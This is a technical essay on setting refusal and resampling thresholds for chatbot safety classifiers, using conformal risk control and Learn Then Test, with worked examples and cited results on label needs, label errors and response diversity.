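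Public chat logs are closer to real traffic, but a threshold set on them can still give a different refusal rate in production. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of one classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic the system refused 0.038%. The rate was below the target in this case, but on another service it could just as easily be above it.

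Sampling should also not treat near copies as separate evidence. If one user retries a prompt twenty times, the twenty responses are weaker evidence about future traffic than responses to twenty unrelated requests. Messoudi and Mansar grouped repeated prompts when splitting their safety data and used only one document per query in their relevance tests.

Next, the provider generates a response to each request with the deployed model, using the same sampling temperature and system prompt. It should store and score these first responses before any existing filter acts, because filtered data will lack the responses most likely to be harmful. A replacement model needs new data even if the scorer still works. When Tsatsos moved the probes unchanged to reasoning models derived from the original ones, AUROC changed by at most 0.042, but the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged at the default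 threshold rose to between 38% and 68%.

The scorer's prompt has to stay fixed too. Hu tested four models on three benchmarks and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In four of the twelve combinations, the swap changed whether the model mainly raised false alarms or mainly missed harm.

Reviewers then label the responses under a written policy, and the provider splits the data into three parts, one to fit the scorer, one to set the threshold and one to test the result. For WildGuardMix, Messoudi and Mansar used 2,000, 849 and 850 examples respectively. A scorer is usually more accurate on the examples it was trained on, so a threshold set on them would let through more harm than expected. Fitting a temperature or choosing between two guards also counts as training the scorer.

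Kramár and colleagues drew their validation and test prompts from different distributions to see whether a threshold still works when traffic changes. This stress test is useful, but it can't replace a test on ordinary traffic, because the formal guarantees require calibration requests and future requests to be exchangeable.

### Which budgets need labels

With fixed costs, as in the running example, neither intervention budget requires labels. The WildChat threshold didn't require them either, because Cunningham and colleagues only had to find the score that 0.1% of conversations exceeded. Estimates like these can be made more precise by scoring more requests, without labeling them. With the running example's 999 requests, a 5% refusal rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and scoring 100,000 requests would reduce it to about 0.07.

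A provider needs labels if the cost depends on whether the response was harmful. If only refusals of harmless responses count against its budget, it has to know which of the refused responses were harmless. A harm budget always requires labels. The 0.05% flag rate of the newer Constitutional Classifiers, for instance, doesn't measure how much harm reaches users.

Benchmark labels can't replace labels from ordinary traffic, because benchmarks contain far more harm. Positive items make up between 44% and 67% of Messoudi and Mansar's test sets, and Hu deliberately balanced harmful and harmless items. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, 9.5% of the responses it shows are harmful, and 5% of its refusals are of harmless responses. In traffic with 3% harmful responses, those shares are about 0.3% and 64%.

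Scores calibrated on the balanced set also overstate the chance of harm in this traffic. If the set and the traffic differ only in the share of responses that are harmful, a score that means a 90% chance of harm on the balanced set means a 22% chance in this traffic.

Prevalence can change which scorer is best. With equal weights on misses and false alarms, Hu found that OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected loss when no more than 5% of content was harmful, although it missed 54% of harmful items. Its loss was low because it rarely flagged anything. But if a miss counts 50 times as much as a false alarm, Hu's error rates imply an expected loss at 3% prevalence of 0.91 units per item for OLMo, against 0.31 for Qwen2.5-32B.

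### How many labels rare harm requires

The minimum of 45 error-free examples, for a 5% budget at 90% confidence, grows quickly when the budget is smaller. Suppose a provider fixes a threshold in advance, labels n of the responses it would show and finds none unsafe. By the same reasoning, certifying a rate below α with 95% confidence requires (1 − α)ⁿ to be at most 5%, so

- n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

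Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of unsafe responses is below 1% takes 299 labelled cases if none are unsafe, or 473 if one is. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases if none are unsafe.

These are minimum sizes, and a provider that collects only the minimum will often fail. A system with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half of the 1% budget, has only a 22% chance of producing 299 safe responses in a row.

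In the running example, a 5% refusal rate leaves about 949 responses to show. The provider can certify an unsafe rate below 1% with 95% confidence only if at most four of them are unsafe. If the refusals catch 20 of the 30 unsafe responses, ten remain, so the provider can't certify this threshold.

For the overall harm rate, refused requests count as safe without labelling because their responses never reach users. If the system refuses 5% of requests, certifying an overall rate below 1% still takes 299 requests, but reviewers have to read only about 284 responses.

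### Oversampling high scores

Random sampling wastes effort when harm is rare, since reviewers spend most of their time on harmless responses. The provider can instead label a larger share of the responses with high unsafety scores, then correct for this by weighting each labelled response by one divided by its chance of selection.

For example, a provider might log 100,000 requests, of which the system would refuse 5,000. Another 10,000 score just below the threshold, and 85,000 score low. Reviewers label 1,000 responses from each of the two groups below the threshold, and find 30 unsafe in the near-threshold group and one in the low-scoring group. The weights are 10 and 85, so an estimated 30 × 10 + 1 × 85 = 385 unsafe responses were shown. The estimated harm rate among shown responses is 385/95,000, or 0.41%. Without the weights, the provider would have calculated 31/2,000, or 1.55%.

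The single unsafe response in the low-scoring group contributes 85 of the estimated 385. If reviewers had found two, the estimate would have been 470. Because of this sensitivity, the standard error is about 100 responses, compared with 135 for 2,000 labels drawn at random from everything shown. The gain is larger when the ranking is better. If only 0.01% of the low-scoring group were unsafe, the standard error would be half that of a random sample, equivalent to using four times as many random labels.

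The provider can't skip labeling the low-scoring group, however good the scorer seems. Even if all 1,000 labels from that group were safe, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate would be 0.3%, or about 255 responses. The formula that gave 299 and 2,995 cases doesn't apply to a weighted sample as a whole. The provider has to bound each group separately, dividing the 5% allowance for error between them, or use a method designed for weighted data.

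### When labels are wrong

When harm is rare, labelling errors that would hardly matter on a balanced test set can badly distort the measured harm rate. Suppose 0.1% of shown responses are unsafe, and reviewers wrongly mark 1% of safe responses as unsafe and miss 10% of unsafe ones. They will mark 1.09% of responses as unsafe (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01), which is about eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of those "unsafe" labels will be wrong.

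A 1% error rate is not pessimistic. Hu had two language models relabel 150 benchmark items, and their agreement with the existing labels implies that each disagreed on roughly 6% of items. Errors should be less frequent in ordinary traffic, which contains many easier cases such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas, but they would have to be very rare for us to measure a 0.1% rate.

Subtracting the expected errors doesn't help much unless the provider knows the error rates very precisely. If it knows both rates exactly, it can recover the true unsafe rate of 0.1%. But if it believes that reviewers wrongly mark 0.9% of safe responses as unsafe when they really mark 1%, its corrected estimate is 0.21%, more than double the true rate.

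A second review of every "unsafe" label works better. Among 3,000 labelled responses, this means rereading about 33, of which about three are actually unsafe. A second review doesn't catch unsafe responses that were labelled "safe", so the provider also needs experts to check a sample of those labels. If reviewers miss 30% of unsafe responses, a certified 1% limit on labelled harm allows a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

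## Setting the refusal threshold

A provider with a refusal budget should use the lowest threshold that stays within it, to stop as much harm as the budget allows. The calibration scores show how many responses each threshold would have refused. Conformal risk control uses those counts to choose a threshold that keeps refusals within the budget on average. The method, introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), requires a loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the threshold moves in one direction. The loss from refusals has an upper limit, and it never rises as the threshold goes up because a higher threshold can't cause a new refusal.

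### Meeting the refusal budget

With n calibration requests and a cost of C per refusal, the provider takes the lowest threshold at which

- C × (refusals in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget.

In the running example, C is 1, the budget is 0.05 and n is 999, so the number of refusals plus one can be at most 50, which allows 49 refusals. The provider sorts the 999 scores and sets the threshold at the 50th highest, leaving 49 scores above it.

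The added 1 counts the request that hasn't arrived yet. If the requests are exchangeable and no scores tie, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking with the 999 calibration scores. It exceeds the 50th highest calibration score exactly when it ranks in the top 50, so the chance of a refusal is 50/1,000, or 5%.

The correction changes nothing here, because 50 refusals out of 999 would already be slightly more than 5%. With 100 calibration requests, however, a provider that refused the top five would refuse a new request with probability 6/101, or 5.9%. The corrected rule allows only four refusals, which lowers the probability to 5/101, just under 5%.

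The proof for unequal costs uses a hypothetical threshold, chosen as if the new request were already in the data. At that threshold, the average cost over all n + 1 requests is within budget. By exchangeability, the new request is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected cost is within budget too. The provider can't compute this threshold, but it can treat the new request as a refusal at the highest possible cost. This gives a threshold at least as high as the hypothetical one. Since raising the threshold never increases the cost, the expected cost stays within budget.

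The worst case therefore grows with the largest loss, not the average one. If refusing a toxicologist counts as a loss of 5 units and refusing anyone else counts as a loss of 1, the provider has to set aside 5 of its 50 units for the new request. Losses from the calibration refusals may then total at most 45 units.

Tied scores leave part of the budget unused. Suppose a judge that scores from 1 to 10 gives 30 responses a 10 and 80 a 9. Refusing only the tens uses 30 of the 49 refusals, but refusing the nines too would take 110. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues break ties by attaching a random number to each observation. A provider that did the same could use the remaining 19 refusals on randomly chosen nines, but it would then treat responses with identical scores differently.

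### What the average leaves open

The 5% is an average over calibration sets, and the provider has only one. If requests are independent and no scores tie, a threshold at the 50th highest of 999 scores has a true refusal rate that follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The true rate exceeds the budget for about 48% of calibration sets, and it falls between roughly 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of all sets.

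Angelopoulos and colleagues saw the same kind of scatter when they used the method to limit the share of tumour pixels that an image model missed. They set a 10% target and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data, with 1,000 calibration images each time. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Some of that scatter comes from measuring the miss rate on 781 test images, but many splits must have ended above 10%.

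A provider that wants the true refusal rate to be at most 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets would have to stop at 40 refusals instead of 49, which lets more harm through. Scoring more requests is usually better, because with 100,000 requests the difference between the two guarantees nearly disappears.

### Meeting a harm budget

A harm budget pushes the threshold the other way. To limit the overall harm rate, the provider takes the highest threshold at which

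- (unsafe responses shown + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the tolerated rate.

If the provider in the running example tolerates unsafe responses on 0.5% of all requests, the number of unsafe responses shown plus one can be at most 5, so the system may show four. The provider sorts the 30 unsafe responses by score and sets the threshold just below the fifth-lowest score. The scores of the 969 safe responses don't affect the threshold, but they determine how many safe responses the system refuses.

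With 999 labeled requests, the method can't meet any limit below 0.1%. It adds one unsafe response for the unseen request, so the rate would be 1/1,000 even if the system showed no unsafe responses. To meet a lower limit, the provider would have to refuse everything or collect more labels.

The average guarantee is also weaker for rare events. The true harm rate at this threshold follows a Beta(5, 995) distribution, whose standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points is nearly half the 0.5% budget. For refusals, the standard deviation was about a seventh of the corresponding budget. The true harm rate exceeds the budget in 44% of calibration sets, and in about 13% it exceeds 0.75%, which is 1.5 times the budget.

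### When the two budgets conflict

Suppose the provider has a better score than the one in the pricing example, which left ten unsafe responses among those shown. With the new score, refusing 49 responses catches 24 of the 30 unsafe ones and leaves six. Reducing that number to four takes 90 refusals. The refusal budget requires a threshold at least as high as the one that refuses 49, and the harm budget requires one no higher than the one that refuses 90, so no threshold meets both budgets.

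More calibration data wouldn't help much. Even if a far larger set had the same proportions, refusing 5% of requests would still leave about 0.6% of requests with an unsafe response, above the 0.5% limit. The provider needs a score that ranks at least 26 of the 30 unsafe responses in the top 49. Otherwise, it has to either raise the refusal budget to 0.091 units per request or accept a harm rate of 0.7%.

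The provider can decide which budget to change by judging how many refusals are as bad as one unsafe response. The 41 extra refusals stop two unsafe responses, or about one for every 20 refusals. If an unsafe response is as bad as 50 refusals, stopping two is worth up to 100 refusals, so the refusal budget is too small. If it is only as bad as ten refusals, stopping two is worth at most 20, and the harm limit is stricter than the provider's own values support.

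The provider should decide before calibrating which budget to relax if the two conflict. Each average guarantee applies to a rule that the provider follows on every calibration set. If the provider always keeps to the harm budget, the harm guarantee holds but the refusal guarantee doesn't. If the provider looks at each result and relaxes whichever limit seems more inconvenient, neither guarantee holds.

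### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Learn Then Test* gives a high-probability guarantee, which suits a harm budget better. It treats risk control as multiple hypothesis testing and presumes that each candidate threshold's risk exceeds the limit until the data show otherwise. Before looking at the calibration data, the provider lists the candidates and fixes the order of testing, here from strictest to most lenient. It tests them in that order, stops at the first failure, and deploys the most lenient threshold that passed.

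The test for the harm rate among shown responses asks how surprising the calibration result would be if the true rate were exactly at the limit. If the system shows N responses, K of them unsafe, and the limit is α, the answer is the binomial p-value

- p = Σ C(N, k) αᵏ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to K,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from N. A threshold passes if p is no greater than the allowance for failure.

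The table applies the test to the running example with a limit of 1%. The last two rows show the thresholds that were in conflict, and the first two show invented stricter candidates.

| Refused | Shown | Unsafe among shown | Observed rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 799 | 2 | 0.25% | 0.014 |
| 150 | 849 | 3 | 0.35% | 0.030 |
| 90 | 909 | 4 | 0.44% | 0.051 |
| 49 | 950 | 6 | 0.63% | 0.164 |

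With a 10% allowance for failure, the provider certifies the first three thresholds and deploys the third, which refuses 90. The last threshold has an observed rate well under 1%, but it isn't certified because a system with a true rate of 1% would do as well or better 16% of the time. With a 5% allowance, the third threshold narrowly fails and the provider has to refuse 150.

None of the candidate thresholds can be certified at a 0.5% limit. The threshold with 90 refusals has an observed rate of 0.44%, below the limit, but its p-value is about 0.52 because a system running exactly at the limit would produce four or fewer unsafe responses about half the time. The strictest candidate also fails, with a p-value of 0.24.

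The same test works for the overall harm rate if N includes all 999 requests and refused responses count as safe. At a 0.5% limit with a 10% allowance, the provider can show only one unsafe response. Under conformal risk control, which gives a weaker guarantee, the provider could show four at the same limit.

The fixed order lets the provider test many candidates without a penalty. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, a provider that ran independent tests on N unsafe thresholds, each with failure allowance δ, would wrongly certify at least one with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ, which is 88% for 20 thresholds and a 10% allowance. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the allowance among the candidates. Each of the four candidates in the table would then get 2.5%, only the first would pass, and the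 provider would refuse 200 responses.

Testing in order avoids this loss. The procedure stops at the first failure, so it can certify a threshold that exceeds the risk limit only if it passes the first such threshold on the list. The probability of wrongly passing that threshold is at most 10%, however many candidates follow. This argument does not hold if the provider orders the candidates after seeing which ones did well on the calibration set.

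When the limit applies to shown responses, a search that starts from the strict end can stop at once, because a very low threshold shows too few responses to pass even if all are safe. Messoudi and Mansar skip candidates that show too few calibration examples to be certifiable. Another option, from *Learn then Test* (2021), is to start the search at several places and divide the allowance among them. With 20 starting points and a 10% allowance, each search gets 0.5%. Certifying a 1% limit then takes 528 shown responses, all safe, compared with 230 for a single search.

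### How the rules compare on real scores

Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways to set a threshold in systems with no human reviewer. The systems had to allow or block every input, and they blocked uncertain ones. The limit applied to the harm rate among allowed inputs. Messoudi and Mansar used the same six datasets as in their calibration tests. For document relevance, the dangerous mistake was discarding a useful document.

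The naive rule used the risk budget as the threshold. The empirical rule looked for the threshold that blocked the fewest harmless inputs while keeping the observed calibration risk within budget. Learn Then Test used the binomial p-value and a 10% allowance. Six budgets from 5% to 50% and 47 pairs of scorer and dataset gave 282 settings for each rule. The table covers the settings in which a rule returned a threshold and allowed at least one test input.

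| Rule | Settings with a measured risk | Over budget | Average excess (points) | Largest excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 | 73.26 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 | 8.57 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 | 3.47 |

The empirical rule went over budget most often, but its overruns were much smaller than the naive rule's. A threshold whose true risk equals the budget will exceed it on about half of all test sets by chance, so 51.7% is roughly what one would expect from a rule that targets the budget with no margin. When the naive rule went over, it missed by about 17 points on average. The reported average excess is lower because it counts settings within budget as zero.

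Learn Then Test achieved its low rate partly by returning no threshold in 129 of the 282 settings, where it could not certify one. It certified a threshold for only 10 of the 47 pairs at a 5% budget, rising to 36 at a 50% budget. A safety gate that falls back to blocking would block everything when certification fails. Few chatbot providers would accept that, so they need to plan what to do in that case.

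The naive rule can also be far too strict. With a 15% risk budget on WildGuardMix, it accepted 68.7% of harmless prompts using the scorer Jev, with a measured risk of 3.3%. Learn Then Test set a higher threshold and accepted 96.8%, with a risk of 12.8%. On the Aegis dataset, using another scorer, Span-01, the naive rule accepted 95.3% of harmless prompts, but 60.9% of everything it accepted was harmful.

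Certifying the threshold means refusing more harmless prompts, and how many more depends on the score, especially at strict budgets. With a 5% budget on WildGuardMix, moving from the empirical rule to Learn Then Test reduced the share of harmless prompts accepted from 83.3% to 77.8% for Jev, but from 72.9% to 42.7% for Qwen3Guard. Their nearly equal AUROCs barely reflect this difference, because AUROC covers the whole range of scores, while the certificate depends on how many harmful prompts score low enough to be allowed.

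Better scores also let Learn Then Test certify a threshold in more settings. After Messoudi and Mansar trained Kev, a small open model, for 37 minutes on about 10,000 examples, the number of settings with a certified threshold rose from 13 to 31 out of 36. On WildGuardMix with a 15% budget, the share of harmless prompts accepted rose from 41.9% to 82.5%. A provider whose budgets conflict may therefore gain more from improving its scorer than from changing the selection rule.

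These results are weaker evidence for chatbot refusals because the scorers judged prompts, documents and agent actions, not chat responses. Each dataset was also split only once, and the strictest budget was 5%, ten times the harm limit in the running example. At a 1% limit, the size of the calibration sets would be an obstacle. ATBench, the set of agent actions, has 250 calibration examples, of which about 131 are safe, so even a perfect scorer couldn't reach the 230 error-free cases needed if the guarantee may fail 10% of the time.

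### Why harm among shown responses is harder to control

Conformal risk control works for the refusal rate and the overall harm rate because each moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. The harm rate among shown responses can rise or fall.

Rewriting the rate as a sum does not remove the difficulty. With a limit of α, each unsafe response shown adds 1 − α to the total, each safe one subtracts α, and refusals add nothing. The harm rate among shown responses is within the limit exactly when the total is zero or less. At a 1% limit, an unsafe response adds 0.99 and a safe one subtracts 0.01, so offsetting one unsafe response takes 99 safe ones. As the threshold rises, the total falls slightly with each additional safe response, then jumps with an unsafe one.

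This breaks the last step of the conformal risk control proof. The provider's threshold is still stricter than the one that would be chosen if the new request were included, but a stricter threshold no longer guarantees a smaller loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

They also offer a repair, which replaces each loss with its worst value at any stricter threshold. The repaired loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, but they warn that the repair is useful only when the original loss nearly behaves this way already. It is useless for the harm rate among shown responses. A safe response reduces the total only when the system shows it, and the system would refuse it at some stricter threshold. The repair therefore removes this reduction for every safe response, and only a threshold that refuses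 everything passes.

Wang and colleagues asked whether this problem arises in practice for the published method LEC. LEC scans every observed score and takes the highest threshold at which the total is −1 or less, a margin meant to cover the unseen case. Wang and colleagues studied wrong answers instead of unsafe ones, but the calculation is the same. In their counterexample, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Answers are wrong when the score is between 0.10 and 0.20 or at least 0.60, and correct otherwise.

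The error rate among shown answers stays within the 20% limit up to a threshold of 0.125. It then climbs to 50% at 0.20, returns to 20% at 0.50, falls to 16.7% at 0.60, and passes 20% again at 0.625. If the calibration set happens to contain few wrong answers, LEC can choose a threshold where the error rate exceeds the limit.

Wang and colleagues calculated the result exactly for 25 calibration examples by enumerating all 3,276 ways they can fall into the four bands. Averaged over calibration sets, 20.8% of shown answers are wrong, which is above the 20% limit even though the method shows no answers for 54% of the sets. This proves that the method has no general guarantee, though an excess of 0.8 points on a tiny calibration set and an artificial distribution isn't alarming in itself.

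One way to restore a guarantee is to measure how much the chosen threshold depends on any single calibration example. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves that if removing one example barely changes the loss, the expected loss can exceed the target only slightly. For a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low, the bound on the excess is

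- 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one example is removed. With 999 examples and a 1% limit, each expected place adds about 0.2 percentage points. A threshold that typically moves three places could therefore use up more than half of the limit.

In an image-classification test with 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% accuracy target, Angelopoulos estimated the possible excess at 0.6 points by repeatedly resampling the calibration data, but left a proof that this method is reliable to future work. Accuracy among answered images was very slightly below target without a correction and slightly above with one. An excess of 0.6 points is small relative to a 10% error limit, but subtracting it from a 1% limit would leave only 0.4%. Wang and colleagues add that the excess in the error rate equals the excess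 in this loss divided by the share of cases shown, so it matters more for a system that refuses often.

Their own remedy begins with a strict threshold, the anchor, and uses separate labelled data to certify that the anchor is safer than required. The system may then raise the threshold past a limited number of further scores. The limit is low enough that the anchor's spare margin would cover the added errors even if every added answer were wrong.

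This leaves little room to raise the threshold when the limit is strict. Suppose the limit is 1% and an anchor shows 80% of responses, of which 0.25% are unsafe. Its margin is 0.8 × (1% − 0.25%), or 0.6% of requests. With 999 calibration examples, the simpler of the two rules Wang and colleagues derive would let the provider raise the threshold by at most five scores, even if the provider knew that margin exactly.

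They tested the method on question answering with a 20% error limit. For one model on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the anchor kept 67.3% of answers and the extended threshold kept 77.5%. Only 7.8% of the kept answers were wrong, well below the limit. On TriviaQA, where the models were wrong far more often, the method kept just 0.4% of the weakest model's answers.

Learn Then Test is the better default for this rate. It kept more answers than this remedy in 51 of 60 comparisons, and its guarantee is stronger because it applies to the deployed threshold, whereas the remedy's still averages over the final calibration set. The binomial test examines each threshold separately, so it remains valid when the rate rises and falls. The only harm is that the search may stop early. In the four-band example, a search from the strict end would stop near 0.125 and miss the acceptable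 region around 0.60, unless the provider had also placed a starting point there.

Other procedures control wrong answers in selective generation, where a language model withholds answers that are likely to be wrong. COIN, for example, calibrates abstention in question answering. A provider could adapt such methods to safety by replacing the label "wrong" with "unsafe", but it would need far more labeled responses if unsafe responses are rarer than wrong answers.

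A provider that refuses few requests can also limit the overall harm rate, which is easier than directly limiting the share of shown responses that are unsafe. If at most 0.5% of all requests lead to an unsafe response being shown, and the system refuses at most 10% of requests, then at most 0.5%/0.9, or about 0.56%, of the responses shown are unsafe.

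## Setting the resampling threshold

Once a provider has chosen a refusal threshold, it can set the diversity threshold by the same kind of counting. It takes the highest diversity threshold at which

- C₂ × (resamples in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget.

This keeps resampling within budget on average, whatever the score measures. It doesn't ensure that the resampled responses were repetitive or that their replacements are better. It also assumes one replacement per request, but a provider that checks the replacement may have to draw several.

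### Measuring diversity

Many diversity scores start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images so that similar items have similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the items have little in common. For n responses with similarities sᵢⱼ, the mean pairwise distance is

- 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − sᵢⱼ), summed over all pairs.

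One can instead group responses by meaning and count the groups. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of how varied model responses are, treats two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names therefore counts as a repeat. To apply this definition, a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled pairs compares each new response with one random member of every existing group and starts a new group if none match. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 held-out pairs according to the main text, or 71% according to the appendix, so its individual decisions are often wrong.

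The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, estimates the effective number of different responses without sorting them. The provider puts the similarities in an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal, divides it by n and computes the eigenvalues μ₁ to μₙ, which sum to 1. The score is

- exp(−Σ μᵢ ln μᵢ).

It is 1 if all the responses are identical and n if no two have anything in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses effective rank, which applies the same formula to the covariance matrix of the embeddings.

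Suppose a model writes four metaphors about time. Two metaphors that make the same comparison have a similarity of 0.9, and two that make different comparisons have a similarity of 0.7.

| Four metaphors | Mean pairwise distance | Distinct meanings | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rivers | 0.10 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Three rivers, one thief | 0.20 | 2 | 1.73 |
| Two rivers, two thieves | 0.23 | 2 | 1.83 |
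| Four different comparisons | 0.30 | 4 | 2.18 |

The count is the same for the two middle rows, while the other scores show more variety in the even split. Four different comparisons have a Vendi score of only 2.18, because different metaphors about time still resemble each other. A provider therefore shouldn't read a Vendi score as a number of ideas.

All three scores describe a set, so they suit the earlier comic request, where each response contains four drawings. A single text answer has no diversity to measure, so the provider has to compare it with earlier responses to the same prompt. The provider can use the answer's highest similarity to any of them, or check whether the answer starts a new group. If there are no earlier responses, the answer should pass.

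### How much models repeat themselves

Zhang and colleagues drew ten responses to each of 1,100 prompts from 20 models. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct responses per prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Smaller models in a family tended to vary more. For example, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 distinct responses, and the 27-billion-parameter version averaged 3.03.

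More variety doesn't always help the user, because bad answers can differ from each other too. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues model a user who asks for another response with probability p, which they set to 0.8. If uᵢ is the quality of response i on a ten-point scale, the value of k responses is

- (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ uᵢ, leaving out any response that repeats an earlier one.

A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score 2.2 out of 10. The smallest Llama model gave the largest number of distinct responses, 6.74, but scored 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27. A provider that resamples for diversity alone could therefore replace a good answer with a worse one.

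These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but later work also finds repetition. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to one query was above 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so drawing the replacement from a second model may add little variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average within-model similarity of 0.805 in 15 newer models.

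Schaeffer and colleagues dispute what such similarity figures mean. Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of responses, with similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference. Those pairs mostly answer different prompts, so they don't share a subject. Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the ideas were identified. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction. It is unknown whether people would repeat themselves less. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced writers, but it failed because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

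A provider that rejected every pair with a similarity above 0.8 would thus reject a fifth to a third of the pairs with different ideas. It would do better to have reviewers label pairs from its own traffic as having the same idea or different ideas, then check how many of each a proposed threshold would reject.

Resampling can also take many draws to produce a different answer. Of the newer models' 617 responses that settled on one metaphor for time, 85% compared it to a river. If a single model chose the river as often and the user had already seen it, each plain redraw would have a 15% chance of producing a different metaphor, so the system would need almost seven redraws on average.

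### Getting a different response

Changing the prompt can raise that chance. Zhang and colleagues tried several methods on three models, generating eight responses to each of 100 prompts. Paraphrasing the prompt or adding a system prompt that asked for unique answers helped only slightly. Showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a different one worked much better, and roughly matched the variety of eight human writers, all authors of the paper. But the prompt grows with each attempt, so later draws take more compute.

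Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The poet prompt raised effective rank within each model from 17.4 to 28.9 on average, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. Rewording can therefore improve an embedding score more than it increases the variety of ideas, so a reworded resample may pass the diversity check without giving the user a new idea.

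Changing how the model picks words has weaker support. Jiang and colleagues tried high-temperature sampling with min-p, a rule that adjusts to the model's confidence. It reduced extreme repetition, but 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity, so the min-p result is weak evidence about other methods.

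Verbalized Sampling avoids separate draws. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as having the model list several responses with a probability for each, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. With either kind of list, a provider can keep the unused responses in reserve, as long as it scores each one for safety before showing it.

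### When repetition is right

If a question has one right answer, a model that knows it should repeat it. Agreement between samples is then evidence that the answer is correct, and a system that resampled until the answer changed would stop only when the model made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues add that consistency matters in medical and legal work. They also describe cases where the right amount of variety is unclear. If asked for the best car to buy, one person would repeat the same recommendation, but a group would name many cars.

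The provider therefore needs to decide which prompts call for variety before it applies the threshold. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort short queries from WildChat. It labeled 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed, so about a quarter had a single valid answer. Zhang and colleagues, who also used WildChat but started from a broader range of prompts, say that the vast majority don't allow several valid answers. A provider can't rely on either figure and has to sort its own traffic.

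The sorting will contain errors. When Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's choices against human labels, the two agreed on 85 of 100 prompts. When in doubt, the provider should treat a prompt as closed, because applying the diversity check to a closed prompt can replace a correct answer with a false one, which is worse than losing some variety on an open prompt.

### Expected draws and caps

Let q be the probability that a draw passes every check, and suppose the system stops at the first pass or after K draws. It makes draw j only if the previous j − 1 draws failed, which happens with probability (1 − q)ʲ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities gives

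- expected draws = (1 − (1 − q)ᴷ) / q;
- share of requests without an accepted response = (1 − q)ᴷ.

With q = 0.6 and K = 3, the system makes 1.56 draws per request on average, and 6.4% of requests end without an accepted response. Raising the cap K to 5 adds only 0.09 draws per request and reduces the failures to 1%. The cost C₂ has to cover every extra draw. If the first draw fails and the system may make two more, it makes 1.4 extra draws on average. At 0.2 units per draw, C₂ is therefore 0.28 units.

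These formulas hold for a single prompt, or for many prompts with the same q, but they can be far off when q varies. Suppose half the prompts have q = 0.9 and half have q = 0.1. With the average q of 0.5, the formula gives two draws per request without a cap. The true figure is (1/0.9 + 1/0.1) / 2, or about 5.6, because the difficult prompts need ten draws each on average. With a cap of three draws, the formula gives a failure rate of 12.5%, but the true rate is 36.5%.

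Each failure also makes it more likely that the prompt is difficult. In this example, the first draw passes 50% of the time, the second 18% and the third 11%. The pass rate would stay constant if q were the same for every prompt, but because q varies, late draws mostly go to prompts where they are unlikely to help. This is a strong reason for a low cap.

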